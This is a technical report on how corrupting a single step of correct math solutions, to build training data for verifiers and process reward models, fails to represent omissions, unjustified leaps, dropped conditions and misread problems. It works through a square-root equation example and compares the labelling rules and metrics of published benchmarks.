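# Omissions, unjustified leaps and misread problems: what corrupting a single step leaves out of training data for mathematical verifiers

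## What is step-local corruption, and which failures might it miss?

In step-local corruption, a program or a language model takes a correct mathematical solution, alters one step to make the solution faulty, and records which step it altered. Researchers use the faulty solutions to train and test verifiers, which are models that judge whether a solution's reasoning holds. Demand for verifiers has grown because language models now write long and difficult proofs, and checking these step by step is becoming a bottleneck, as Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues observe in *LeanPRM* (2026).

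Many of the mistakes that models make on their own do not resemble a single corrupted step in an otherwise correct solution. A model may leave out a check, assert something it should derive, ignore a condition in the problem, or correctly solve a slightly different problem. It is an open question whether a verifier trained on corrupted steps will recognise these failures, and this matters to anyone who uses the verifier to decide which proofs to accept.

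### Steps, and the models that judge them

Take the problem of finding all real x with √(x+3) = x+1. A correct solution might run as follows.

1. Square both sides: x + 3 = (x + 1)².
2. Expand the right side: x + 3 = x² + 2x + 1.
3. Collect terms and factor: x² + x − 2 = (x − 1)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 1 or x = −2.
4. Check both values in the original equation. At x = 1 both sides equal 2. At x = −2 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so −2 fails.
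5. The only real solution is x = 1.

The solution needs its fourth step because squaring can introduce false solutions. Every x that satisfies the original equation also satisfies the squared one, but so does any x that makes the original two sides equal in size and opposite in sign, such as −2.

A step is one numbered unit of a written solution. The steps before it form its prefix and the steps after it its continuation. The mathematics doesn't determine where one step ends and the next begins, so the solution above could as well have three steps or nine. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to begin each step on a new line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, a widely used test set for verifiers, found that models' own blank lines split some solutions into fragments and left others in dense paragraphs,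 so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. Where the breaks fall matters because a label applies to a whole step, and a long step can contain both a sound calculation and a missing reason.

Any model that judges the individual steps of a solution is a step verifier. A process reward model (PRM) is a step verifier that gives each step a numerical score. In the version that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, set out, the score r_t is the probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the solution up to that point. The probability that the first error lies at step j is then

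r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j).

If a PRM gives 0.95 to the first step of a solution and 0.10 to the second, it puts the probability of a first error at step 2 at 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Many users apply a simple cut-off instead. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, the predicted error is the first step with a score below 0.5, and a solution with no such step counts as correct. (Some PRMs estimate something else, namely the chance that a partial solution will go on to reach the right answer.)

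A critic is a language model that judges a solution by writing out its assessment. Zheng and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the position of the earliest error, or −1 if they found none. Human experts had already labeled each solution in the same way. Most of the tests discussed here compare a verifier's output with this human label, called the first-error label.

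### Why training needs faulty solutions with marked errors

Standard PRM training, as Gadetsky and colleagues describe it, teaches the model to give a high probability to the true position of the first error, so each training solution must be labelled with that position. Correct solutions alone are not enough, because a model that called every step correct would fit them perfectly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train a verifier with a reward that discourages accepting every step. For a faulty proof, they multiply the fraction of correct steps that the verifier accepts by the fraction of incorrect steps that it rejects. If the proof has steps of both kinds, the product is zero when the verifier accepts every step or rejects every step.

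Knowing where a solution goes wrong is also more useful than knowing only that it is wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that most model-written solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" gives little information. If the error's position is marked, the model can learn how many steps were sound and which one was not.

One of the examples in *ProcessBench* shows why the label concerns the first error only. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The model Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and arrived at 28. The true identity has a minus sign, and the right answer is 152. After the false identity, though, the algebra is in order, and Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of such later steps as debatable. (The example is also a reminder that natural errors, those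 a model makes while trying to solve the problem, can be plain false statements in a single step.)

People can supply these labels, but it takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Harder material takes much longer to label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify* that labeling 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions took more than 500 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per step. Even experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five annotators per solution and still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed on the result.

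A cheaper method produces what we can call rollout labels. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the known final answer is used to estimate that step's quality. Zheng and colleagues object that the estimate depends on which model writes the completions, and that a correct answer does not guarantee correct steps. Among the solutions in their collection with correct final answers, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, their hardest source. Proofs are a more basic problem for this method because they have no final answer to compare.

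### How researchers plant errors

Whoever plants an error in a solution knows where it is, so there is no need to pay experts to find it or to infer its position from rollouts. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) use a very pure form of step-local corruption in *StructReward*. They take solutions with correct answers to problems that combine text and images, and have a strong language model rewrite exactly one step while keeping the content, number and order of the others. An automatic check discards any sample in which more than one step has changed materially. They change only one step because naturally incorrect solutions may contain several interacting errors, which would leave more doubt about what the model in training should find.

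If the continuation is left untouched, the later steps no longer build on the altered one. To avoid this, Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, recompute the later steps. They start from a chain of formal logical deductions, corrupt the conclusion at a chosen step, and derive everything after it from the corrupted state. For most error types, they then use a symbolic prover to check whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the prefix, and reject the sample if it does. Finally, they translate the chain into ordinary language.

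Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used a looser design for the benchmark *PRMBench*. They asked GPT-4o to turn correct PRM800K solutions into faulty ones according to a list of error categories. The results average 2.1 faulty steps out of 13.4, so the damage often extends beyond one step. People can also plant errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written answers and were told to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Most of the new critic's training data came from this procedure.

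Planted errors are not limited to arithmetic slips. The categories in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) range from sign flips and dropped terms to unjustified inferences and jumps in logic, although that paper uses the errors to train a model that solves problems, not one that verifies solutions. One of Song and colleagues' categories covers missing premises and conditions. However, an edited solution may not contain the kind of error its category describes, and several of these researchers are cautious about how closely their errors resemble natural ones. Chi and Wang concede that their predefined templates may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning. Pandit and colleagues make the same point about injected errors in general, so they use only unedited model solutions.

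Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also avoid planting errors. They ask a model to prove a theorem, writing each sentence alongside a line of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, and they take the first line that fails as the first error. In the resulting faulty proofs, the most common kind of first error is an unjustified assumption. This finding calls for some caution, because a second model reviewed 30 steps flagged this way and rated 13 of them sound. Still, it gives reason to look closely at failures caused by what a solution leaves out.

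### One corruption and five natural failures

Suppose an editor changes only step 2 of the solution to the square-root problem, expanding (x + 1)² as x² + 1. If the later steps stay as they were, step 3 no longer follows from step 2, but the solution still ends with the right answer. If the editor recomputes the later steps, the equation becomes x² − x − 2 = 0, with roots 2 and −1. Both fail the check in step 4, so the solution concludes that no real x works. In either version, step 2 contains a false equation, which a verifier can find by redoing the expansion.

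The table sets the recomputed version beside five failures that a model could produce without any editing.

| What happens in the solution | Answer given | Where a false statement appears |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)² becomes x² + 1, and the later steps follow from it | no real solution | the expansion in step 2 |
| The check in step 4 is missing | 1 and −2 | only the final answer |
| "Clearly only 1 works" replaces the check | 1 | nowhere |
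| The solver notes that x ≥ −1, then drops the condition after squaring | 1 and −2 | only the final answer |
| The solver reads the equation as √x + 3 = x + 1 | 4 | the restated problem, and the answer as a reply to the original |
| The solver finds x = 1 but reports x + 1 | 2 | only the final answer |

The missing check is an omission, meaning a case, check or derivation that the solution needs but lacks. Everything up to "x = 1 or x = −2" is true if we read that line as a list of candidates. The error arises when the solver presents the candidates as solutions.

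"Clearly only 1 works" is an unjustified leap, a claim that the preceding steps do not support. The claim is true here, so comparing final answers or searching for false statements would not detect the problem. Labelling rules differ on whether such a step counts as an error. The solution lacks completeness, which means establishing everything the problem asks for. "Find all real x" requires a proof that 1 is a solution and that no other real number is, and this step proves neither.

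In the next row, the solver first notes that a square root is never negative, so x + 1 cannot be negative and x must be at least −1. As long as this condition is kept, squaring introduces no false solutions, and −2 is ruled out. A solver who squares and then forgets the condition keeps −2. This is a dropped condition, a requirement of the problem that the solution never uses or checks. It leads to the same wrong answer as the missing check, but a different sentence would repair it.

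The last two rows are misread problems, in which the solution answers a question other than the one posed. One solver restates the equation as √x + 3 = x + 1, gets √x = x − 2, squares it to get x² − 5x + 4 = 0, finds 1 and 4, and correctly rejects 1. A verifier that checked each line only against the line before would find nothing wrong after the opening restatement. The other solver, who reports x + 1, solves the right equation but gives the value of the wrong quantity. None of the five failures resembles the false expansion, but that does not settle whether an edit to one step could produce each of them.

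Real solutions show the same patterns on a larger scale. Pandit and colleagues describe an olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 began a proof by cases and ignored one of the cases. Human annotators rejected both steps, but the verifier under study, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted them. The researchers chose these two examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but the researchers call the acceptance of partial or under-justified claims a recurring theme in that verifier's output.

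### Measuring a verifier

Most scores in this field are based on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of faulty items that it rejects. An item may be a single step or a whole solution. When the task is to find the first error, the verifier gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the exact step.

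Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates. The F1 score, as *ProcessBench* uses the term, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

Elsewhere F1 usually combines precision and recall, so Pandit and colleagues call this version "Balanced F1". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues still use both measures, reporting F1 on *ProcessBench* and balanced accuracy on *Hard2Verify*.

The harmonic mean, F1, gives lopsided verifiers much lower scores than balanced accuracy does. On the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 100% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 7.7% of the faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy is about 54, while its F1 is 14.3. A verifier that accepted everything would have a balanced accuracy of 50 and an F1 of 0. Tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question would also score 50, but picking the right step out of ten is harder,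 so a first-error score somewhat below 50 can still be better than guessing.

Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of failure. Zheng and colleagues did not require their annotators to record error types because they considered classifying the errors intractable. If 80 of the 100 faulty solutions in a test set contained a miscalculation and the other 20 an omission, a verifier that located every miscalculation, missed every omission and accepted 95% of the correct solutions would have an F1 of about 87.

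## Can editing one step represent an omission, a leap or a misread problem?

The answer depends on which changes count as editing one step and on how the solution is divided into steps. Several papers provide useful definitions but don't address the question in this form, so the classification of edits below and the tests on the square-root problem are this report's own analysis.

### The possible edits

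P is the problem, and s₁ to s_T are the steps of its solution. In the running example, P is to find all real x with √(x+3) = x+1, and T is 5. Someone can spoil the solution in one of the following ways.

- Replace a step s_k. The editor can then keep the continuation, cut it off, or regenerate it so that it follows from the new step.
- Delete a step, with the same choices about the continuation.
- Alter P and leave every step alone.

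Chi and Wang's method replaces a step and regenerates the rest of the solution. Researchers have also deleted steps. *ROSCOE* (2022), a suite of automatic measures for step-by-step reasoning, tested its measures on solutions with a removed step, and on others with negated steps, shuffled steps or changed numbers.

Altering P doesn't change the text of the solution, but it can change the correct label for a step, because the verifier also takes the problem as input.

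The table gives an edit that produces each failure from the square-root example and each of three closely related failures. Step numbers match the original solution.

| Failure | An edit that produces it | Where the first-error label falls |
|---|---|---|
| "Clearly only 1 works" stands in for the check | replace step 4, keep step 5 | step 4, if unsupported claims count as errors |
| The check is missing, and the answer is 1 | delete step 4, keep step 5 | step 5, whose words have not changed |
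| The check is missing, and the answer is 1 and −2 | delete step 4, regenerate step 5 | the new step 5 |
| The solution stops at "x = 1 or x = −2" | cut everything after step 3 | no obvious step |
| The solver notes that x ≥ −1, then forgets it | start from a solution that uses the condition, delete the step that applies it, regenerate the ending | the final step |
| The solver reads the equation as √x + 3 = x + 1 | replace step 1 and regenerate the rest, or alter P | step 1 |
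| The solver reports x + 1 | replace step 5 | step 5 |
| The solution ignores a condition without affecting any of its own claims | alter P | possibly no step |

Only the rows that begin with "replace" are step-local corruption in the strict sense of altering one step.

### Leaps

A leap is the easiest of these failures to introduce. The editor replaces the check in step 4 with "Clearly only 1 works" and leaves step 5 unchanged. In Chi and Wang's notation, a step consists of supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion, so the edit keeps the conclusion and removes the other two parts. The result closely matches what the grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) call a "justification gap", a fault in a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete.

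A quality filter can still throw the leap out. The claim that only 1 works follows from the prefix, because the original equation and the two candidates settle it, so Chi and Wang's prover check would reject it as an error. Their check establishes whether a claim follows, whereas the fault in a leap is that the solver has not shown that it follows. Applied to this example, the filter would let through a false leap, such as "Clearly only −2 works", and reject the true one. (For errors of structure, such as using a rule in the wrong direction, Chi and Wang apply other checks, since the altered conclusion may still be true.)

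Rollout labels would have a similar blind spot. Most completions that start from "Clearly only 1 works" should end with the answer 1, so the step would receive a high score.

### Omissions

Deleting step 4 and keeping step 5 gives a solution that goes from "x = 1 or x = −2" straight to "The only real solution is x = 1." *Mind the Gap* (2025) formalizes this situation with a function V, which is true of two adjacent steps when the transition between them is sufficiently detailed and sound. Where V(s_k, s_(k+1)) is false, the solution has a "thought leap", and one or more steps are missing between s_k and s_(k+1). This definition locates the fault between two steps, which suited the researchers' goal of training a model to fill such gaps.

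A first-error label cannot mark a gap between steps. In the notation of Gadetsky and colleagues, the label is a number from 1 to T, or T + 1 if there is no error. An omission therefore has to be marked at a step that is still in the solution, most naturally the later step that needed the missing material. *Ask-Before-Detection* (2024), a study of error detection in word problems, follows this convention. Its prompt has the model write "missing step" against a written step whose expressions lack support from the question or from earlier steps.

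As a result, "The only real solution is x = 1" is labelled correct in the original solution and faulty in the edited one, although the words are identical. The labels are consistent if we treat them as labels on prefixes, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does. But to tell the two versions apart, a verifier has to detect that something is missing from the earlier text, whereas it can detect a false expansion of (x + 1)² from what is written.

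The position of the edit can also differ from the position of the error. Consider another correct solution to the same problem.

1. A square root is never negative, so x + 1 ≥ 0 and x ≥ −1.
2. Square both sides and expand: x + 3 = x² + 2x + 1.
3. Collect terms and factor: x = 1 or x = −2.
4. Since x ≥ −1, the only solution is x = 1.

If an editor deletes step 1, the next two steps are still sound. The gap matters only in the last step, which relies on a condition the solution no longer establishes. A program that records the position of the edit will mark the error at the start, two steps too early.

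Some deletions do no harm. A reader of the original five-step solution can get from x + 3 = (x + 1)² to x² + x − 2 = 0 without seeing the expansion. In one algebra problem from *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024), the model's full-length answer divides an equation by C but leaves one term undivided, while its answer with a skipped step is correct. In *Learning What to Learn* (2026), a model rates the damage from deleting a step on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, with instructions not to fill in the missing logic itself. Anyone who deletes steps to create errors would need a similar check and would have to decide how much damage counts as an error.

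Replacing a step can imitate an omission, but it may change the kind of error. Suppose the editor replaces the check with "Both values satisfy the equation" and regenerates the ending, so that the answer becomes 1 and −2. A solver who forgets to check would give the same answer without making that false statement. In the edited solution, the statement appears before the answer, and a verifier can refute it by substituting −2.

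An omission can be hard to detect from the remaining text alone, as an experiment outside mathematics illustrates. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) removed premises from chains of moral reasoning about images and scored the results with two of *ROSCOE*'s measures. The measure of missing steps, which used the undamaged chain as a reference, changed greatly (an effect size of 2.38), while the measure of internal contradiction barely changed (0.03). A verifier judging a new solution usually has no complete version to compare it with.

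Omissions at the end of a solution are the hardest to label. If the original solution stops after step 3, it ends with "x = 1 or x = −2." *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, would classify this as an "incomplete argument". That category covers proofs that omit a necessary case, boundary condition or key derivation, and proofs that stop before establishing their conclusion. False assertions and miscalculations have separate categories.

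Jia and colleagues assume that a solution is correct if and only if every step is. They count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. By that test, all three remaining steps are still correct, so the assumption implies that the shortened solution is correct. That verdict is reasonable if the solver is still working but mistaken if the solver claims to be done, and the text is the same in both cases.

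In training, Jia and colleagues judge a whole solution by its final answer. If the solver gave both candidates as the answer, the solution would count as faulty, and the model would have to find the fault among the steps.

Omissions are hard to label in some annotation formats. One prompt in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has the annotating model judge whether a solution "completely and correctly" solves the problem, then copy out the exact text of every error. If the solution omits a check, there is no text to copy, so the annotator can either quote a nearby sentence or leave the omission out.

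### Misread problems and dropped conditions

Replacing one step is enough to introduce a misreading that the solver states openly. The editor rewrites step 1 as "We need √x + 3 = x + 1, so √x = x − 2" and regenerates the rest, which leads to the answer 4. If the editor keeps the old continuation instead, step 2 will expand a square unrelated to the new equation, and the result will look like parts of two different solutions, less coherent than a natural misreading usually is.

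Altering the problem P produces a coherent misreading without anyone having to write an error. For example, a correct solution to √x + 3 = x + 1 can be placed under the original problem. Each step is valid for the altered equation, and the error label goes on the first step that does not hold for P.

*RCOT* (2023) uses the same idea in reverse to detect mistakes. A language model reads a solution and reconstructs the problem the solution appears to answer. The method then breaks the original and reconstructed problems into lists of conditions and compares them. The solver has overlooked or distorted any original condition that cannot be inferred from the reconstruction, and has invented any condition that appears only in the reconstruction. The method also compares the two questions to check whether the solver answered the wrong one. It treats a solution that misreads its problem as a solution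 to a different problem, and changing P creates the same mismatch between problem and solution.

Representing the solver who reports x + 1 takes even less editing. Replacing step 5 with "So x + 1 = 2, and the answer is 2" is enough, and no steps follow that would need repair.

A solver can overlook a condition in the problem without writing a faulty step. Suppose P had asked for all *negative* real x with √(x+3) = x+1. The correct answer would be that there are none. If the solver overlooked the word "negative" and wrote the original five steps, each would still be true and supported, including the last, because 1 is the only real solution of the equation.

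A grader could mark step 5 as wrong by reading it as "the answer is 1", which is a reasonable reading of a final line but goes beyond what the line states. Without that reading, no step is false or unsupported, so the solution has to be labeled "no error". The earlier example of a dropped condition is easier to label, because forgetting x ≥ −1 leads the solver to state wrongly that −2 is a solution.

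### Correctness and completeness

These last cases have something in common: every statement in the solution can be right while the solution as a whole falls short. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a single-author preprint, draws the distinction for problems that ask for all values with some property. Let φ be the property and C the set of values that the solver proposes. Correctness means that every proposed value has the property:

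for every c in C, φ(c) holds.

Completeness means that the solver has proposed every value that has the property:

for every x, if φ(x) holds, then x is in C.

An answer can contain only correct values and still omit some, or contain every correct value along with wrong ones. In one of Yin's experiments, a system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose true answer was the set {0, 2}. A program substituted 2 and accepted the answer because 2 worked. It could not detect the missing 0 because it tested only the values the system gave it. Yin found the omission by using a symbolic solver to compute the whole solution set and comparing that set with the proposed answer.

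Yin presents the limit of substitution as a matter of definition, so the example only needs to illustrate it. Checking more sample points doesn't solve the problem, because a missed value can always lie between them. In a run of 20 problems that used a sampling-based check, all three false passes involved a candidate or a gap that the sample had missed.

The square-root example shows why we need to distinguish correctness from completeness. The answer "1 and −2" is complete in Yin's sense because it includes every solution, but it is incorrect because −2 does not satisfy the equation. The answer "1" is both correct and complete, even if the solver wrote "clearly" and showed no work. Yin's definition concerns only the set of proposed answers, so it is narrower than the completeness that a written proof needs.

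In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove what checking individual statements can guarantee. Their method turns a solution into an ordered list of claims, c₁ to c_n. Suppose a reliable verifier confirms that each claim follows from the problem and the claims before it. Then c₁ is established from the problem alone, c₂ from the problem and c₁, and so on by induction up to c_n.

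To conclude that the answer is also complete, Zou and colleagues must further assume that every completeness requirement in the problem follows from at least one claim on the list. Their example is x² = 4 with the proposed answer x = 2. The value passes substitution, but the problem requires the full solution set, so the claim that the proposed set equals {−2, 2} fails.

The solution may never make such a claim, so Zou and colleagues distinguish their claims from the solution's steps and let the list include completeness claims that the solver did not state. They acknowledge that their method may leave a requirement off the list, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

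The same reasoning applies to a verifier that judges only the written steps. In the original solution, step 5 states that 1 is the *only* real solution, which completes the answer because the question asks for all solutions. Suppose step 5 instead read "So x = 1 is a real solution." This sentence is true, and step 4 supports it, but the solution is now incomplete. The edit is simple to make but difficult to label, because the new step contains no error by Jia and colleagues' definition.

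Test sets can rely on the same assumption. Pandit and colleagues derive the verdict on a whole solution from the human step labels, and count a solution as correct only if every step is correct. If annotators recognise that a solution is incomplete but can't attribute the omission to any step, the verdict doesn't reflect the omission.

Formal checking alone can miss an omitted case. Yin points to Safe, a system that uses the proof checker Lean to verify individual steps. Lean checks the proof of each statement it receives, but a language model writes those statements and so determines which cases they cover. If the model leaves out a case, the remaining statements can all have valid proofs.

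### How the answer depends on where the steps are cut

So far the five steps have been fixed, but where to divide them is a choice. When steps 4 and 5 of the original solution are separate, leaving out the check requires a deletion. If they are joined, the editor can leave it out by rewriting the joined step as "So the only real solution is x = 1." The error is then a leap within a step instead of an omission before one.

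Any set of edits confined to steps i to j becomes a single replacement if those steps are joined into one. If the entire solution counts as one step, one replacement can turn it into any faulty solution. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that divides a solution into parts and gives each part a reward, so a model that gives one score to the whole solution is a trivial PRM with a single step. The claim that editing one step can represent any failure is therefore trivially true unless it comes with a rule for dividing solutions into steps.

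When steps are finer, deleting one may remove only part of a check. The PRM in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) judges segments that end at full stops and semicolons. Split this way, the check in step 4 becomes three segments, so removing it takes three deletions. Deleting only the last segment leaves a solution that tests x = 1 but not x = −2, which is a missing case.

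*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds that the field lacks a principled way to decide where a reasoning step begins and ends, and that PRMs sometimes penalise valid partial steps because the text was split at an awkward place. *StepWiser* (2025) compares splitting at blank lines with a method in which the model segments its own reasoning. In its example, splitting at blank lines produces too many pieces and often separates an explanation from its equation. If an editor deletes the piece containing the explanation, the equation remains without its justification. If both were in one step, deleting that step would remove them together.

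Larger steps make failures easier to represent, but their labels locate the error less precisely.

The system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) checks a solution in pieces of several sizes. It divides the solution into two parts, divides each part again, and stops at a set depth or when a model judges that a part needs no further splitting. It then looks for errors in the whole solution and in every piece. Nie and colleagues expect checking the whole solution to reveal problems with the overall argument, and checking small pieces to focus attention on particular claims. Checking larger pieces may also make it possible to mark an omission that can't be assigned to any single sentence.

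Recutting the solution into different steps cannot turn a change to the problem P into a change to the solution, because P is not one of the steps.

### The form of a failure and the cases that models produce

If a solution has suitable step boundaries and any edit is allowed, an editor can give it the *form* of nearly any failure discussed here. Whether the edited solutions resemble those in which models fail on their own is an empirical question, and constructing an example of each form doesn't answer it. The reasons given below to expect differences are inferences from how the edits work and from published descriptions of natural errors.

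If an editor deletes a derivation from a correct solution and keeps the rest, the claim that depended on it is still true. The unsupported claim in a natural leap may be false. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, illustrates its error categories with a solution that calls every maximal configuration "automatically balanced". The solver gives no proof, and the claim is false. To create such a leap, an editor has to invent a plausible false claim and rewrite the later steps to build on it. If a verifier's training data came only from deletions, every unsupported claim in it would be true.

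Natural failures can also extend through a whole solution. The grading instructions for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, describe "overgeneralization", in which a proof handles one or more specific cases and then declares the general result. If a correct proof spends six steps on the general argument, replacing one of them with a worked example leaves five that still treat the general case, whereas a model that overgeneralized on its own would give no general argument at all.

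Keeping the original continuation may also reveal the edit. One *ComBench* category covers solutions that never find the central idea, such as the invariant that controls a process. If an editor deletes the invariant from a correct proof, later steps will probably still refer to it. A verifier could learn to detect these dangling references, but this would not help it assess solutions that never contained the idea. Regenerating the continuation removes this clue, but the model that regenerates it may fill the gap.

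According to the Open Proof Corpus grading instructions, the model was instructed not to skip steps or call them trivial, and graders should assume that it cannot derive any step it treats this way. This rule is not a measurement, but it suggests that natural omissions may be concentrated in the harder steps, whereas deleting steps at random would remove many routine ones.

An omission may also be smaller than a step. *AdvancedMathBench* gives the example of a proof that takes limits at the points z ± δ without ensuring that the relevant distribution function is continuous there. A correct proof could ensure this with half a sentence about the choice of δ. Deleting whole steps would never remove that half-sentence alone, and an editor who rewrote the step to leave it out would first have to recognise that it mattered.

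## When does a true but unsupported step count as an error?

Suppose a solver reaches "x = 1 or x = −2", writes "Clearly only 1 works" as step 4, and gives the answer 1. Everything in this solution is true, and a reader can confirm the unsupported claim with two substitutions. An annotator could mark step 4 as the first error or label the solution "no error". The makers of the main datasets chose different rules, so the same gap can be an error in one dataset and acceptable in another.

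### The rules behind the labels

Zheng and colleagues asked the annotators of *ProcessBench* to look for four kinds of error: mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors. Completeness errors include missing conditions, constraints or "necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity". By this wording, a missing justification counts as an error only if the solution's validity depends on it.

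That can still be read in two ways. "Clearly only 1 works" is acceptable if a valid solution only has to reach the right answer through true statements. But if it also has to establish that answer, the missing check matters, because the solution never rules out −2. An annotator could also call the step a logical error, since that category covers "unwarranted assumptions" and has no condition about validity. Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to use their own expertise for anything outside the four categories.

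Annotators agreed much less about faulty solutions than about correct ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest source, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the solutions that ended up labelled correct but on only 47.8% of those labelled faulty. Zheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of the problems. An ambiguous rule about missing reasons may have contributed, but we can't tell because error types weren't recorded.

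One of their filters also affects omissions, because it discarded any solution that had a wrong final answer but no step that the annotators judged faulty. The solver in the earlier example overlooks the word "negative" in the problem and correctly finds that 1 is the only real solution. If annotators accept every step, the filter removes this solver's work from the benchmark. The discarded solutions made up less than 1% of the total, mostly on olympiad-level problems.

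Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to label each step in PRM800K as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. A true but unsupported step might count as neutral, although that description doesn't mention missing reasons. Users of the data can treat neutral steps as either correct or incorrect.

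Pandit and colleagues set a stricter standard for *Hard2Verify*. A solver who writes "X follows from Y" gets no credit unless Y is justified and properly used. When a step relies on a theorem or earlier result, annotators must confirm that the assumptions of that result hold and that the solver stated and applied its conclusion correctly.

Even so, solvers don't have to write everything out. If a solver proves one case and says that another follows "by a similar argument", the annotators check whether the argument carries over. "Clearly only 1 works" is harder to classify. The claim can be deduced from the earlier steps, as the instructions require, but the solver doesn't point to any argument. The instructions also list an "unfounded logical leap" as an error, so a strict annotator would probably reject the step.

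The instructions also specify where to mark an omission. If an intermediate result leaves out a case, annotators mark the step that states the result. If the whole proof leaves out a case, they mark its last step. They can therefore label a solution faulty because it is incomplete, even when every sentence in it is true.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark the first step that is not justified, whether or not the gap affects the rest of the proof. In their data, a step counts as not justified when the line of Lean code written for it fails and a second model attributes the failure to the mathematics rather than the code.

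They also mark the last step of a proof that stops too early. In one of their examples, a proof about sums of quadratics ends at step 19 with "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i." This definition can't be false, but they label the step incorrect because the proof never establishes the two zeros claimed in the theorem. Of the systems they compared on this proof, only a verifier trained under their convention flagged the step. The others may have failed to detect that the proof was incomplete, or they may have detected it but had no rule for which step to mark.

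Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to say which step lacks support. The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so the exponents have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 of the proof is that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate matching pairs. The justification given is a sketch of an induction that keeps removing a matching pair as long as more than 512 numbers remain.

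The Lean line for step 5 failed, and the step is labelled an unjustified assumption. But the sketch does give the count it claims when read as ordinary prose. The more serious gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products as if every pair gave a different root, although (1, 36) and (4, 9) both give 6. Two of the four commercial models tested raised their first objection at step 6, and the other two accepted the whole proof. The benchmark counts all four as wrong.

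### What happens after the first error

The rules also differ in how they label later steps. For example, a ten-step proof might assert a lemma without support in step 3 and use it only in step 10. If everyone agrees that step 3 is an error, the labels are as follows.

| Rule | Faulty steps |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: record only the first error | 3, with no labels after it |
| Song and colleagues: mark only the steps that contain an error | 3 |
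| Pandit and colleagues: mark the error and whatever derives from it | 3 and 10 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues: mark the first error and every later step | 3 to 10 |

A verifier that has learned one of these rules will lose points under another, even if its analysis of the proof is entirely correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore compared only the position of the first error when they used *PRMBench*, the benchmark by Song and colleagues, instead of using its default score.

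Training then builds the rule into the verifier. The full reward that they use is

r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × V.

R is the share of correct steps accepted times the share of faulty steps rejected, and V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Under their rule, "Clearly only 1 works" makes steps 4 and 5 faulty. A verifier that rejects both gets a reward of 1. If it rejects only step 5, R is 1 × ½ and the reward is 0.65. If it accepts the leap as something any reader could fill in, R and V are both 0, and so is the reward.

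### Labels from sampled continuations

Rollout labels are assigned without judging whether a step is supported. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discuss, is one method that produces them.

1. Give a model the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
2. Have the model finish the solution N times.
3. Compare each final answer with the known answer.
4. Score the step by the share of answers that are correct, or mark it good if at least one is.

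Suppose the problem asks for the value of x² + x, where x is a real solution of √(x+3) = x+1. The known answer is 2. A continuation that checks the candidates, 1 and −2, keeps x = 1 and gets 1 + 1 = 2. A continuation that skips the check also gets 2, because both candidates are roots of x² + x − 2 = 0. Even the false step "So 1 and −2 are both solutions" would get a perfect score, and the labels would not show that the check was missing.

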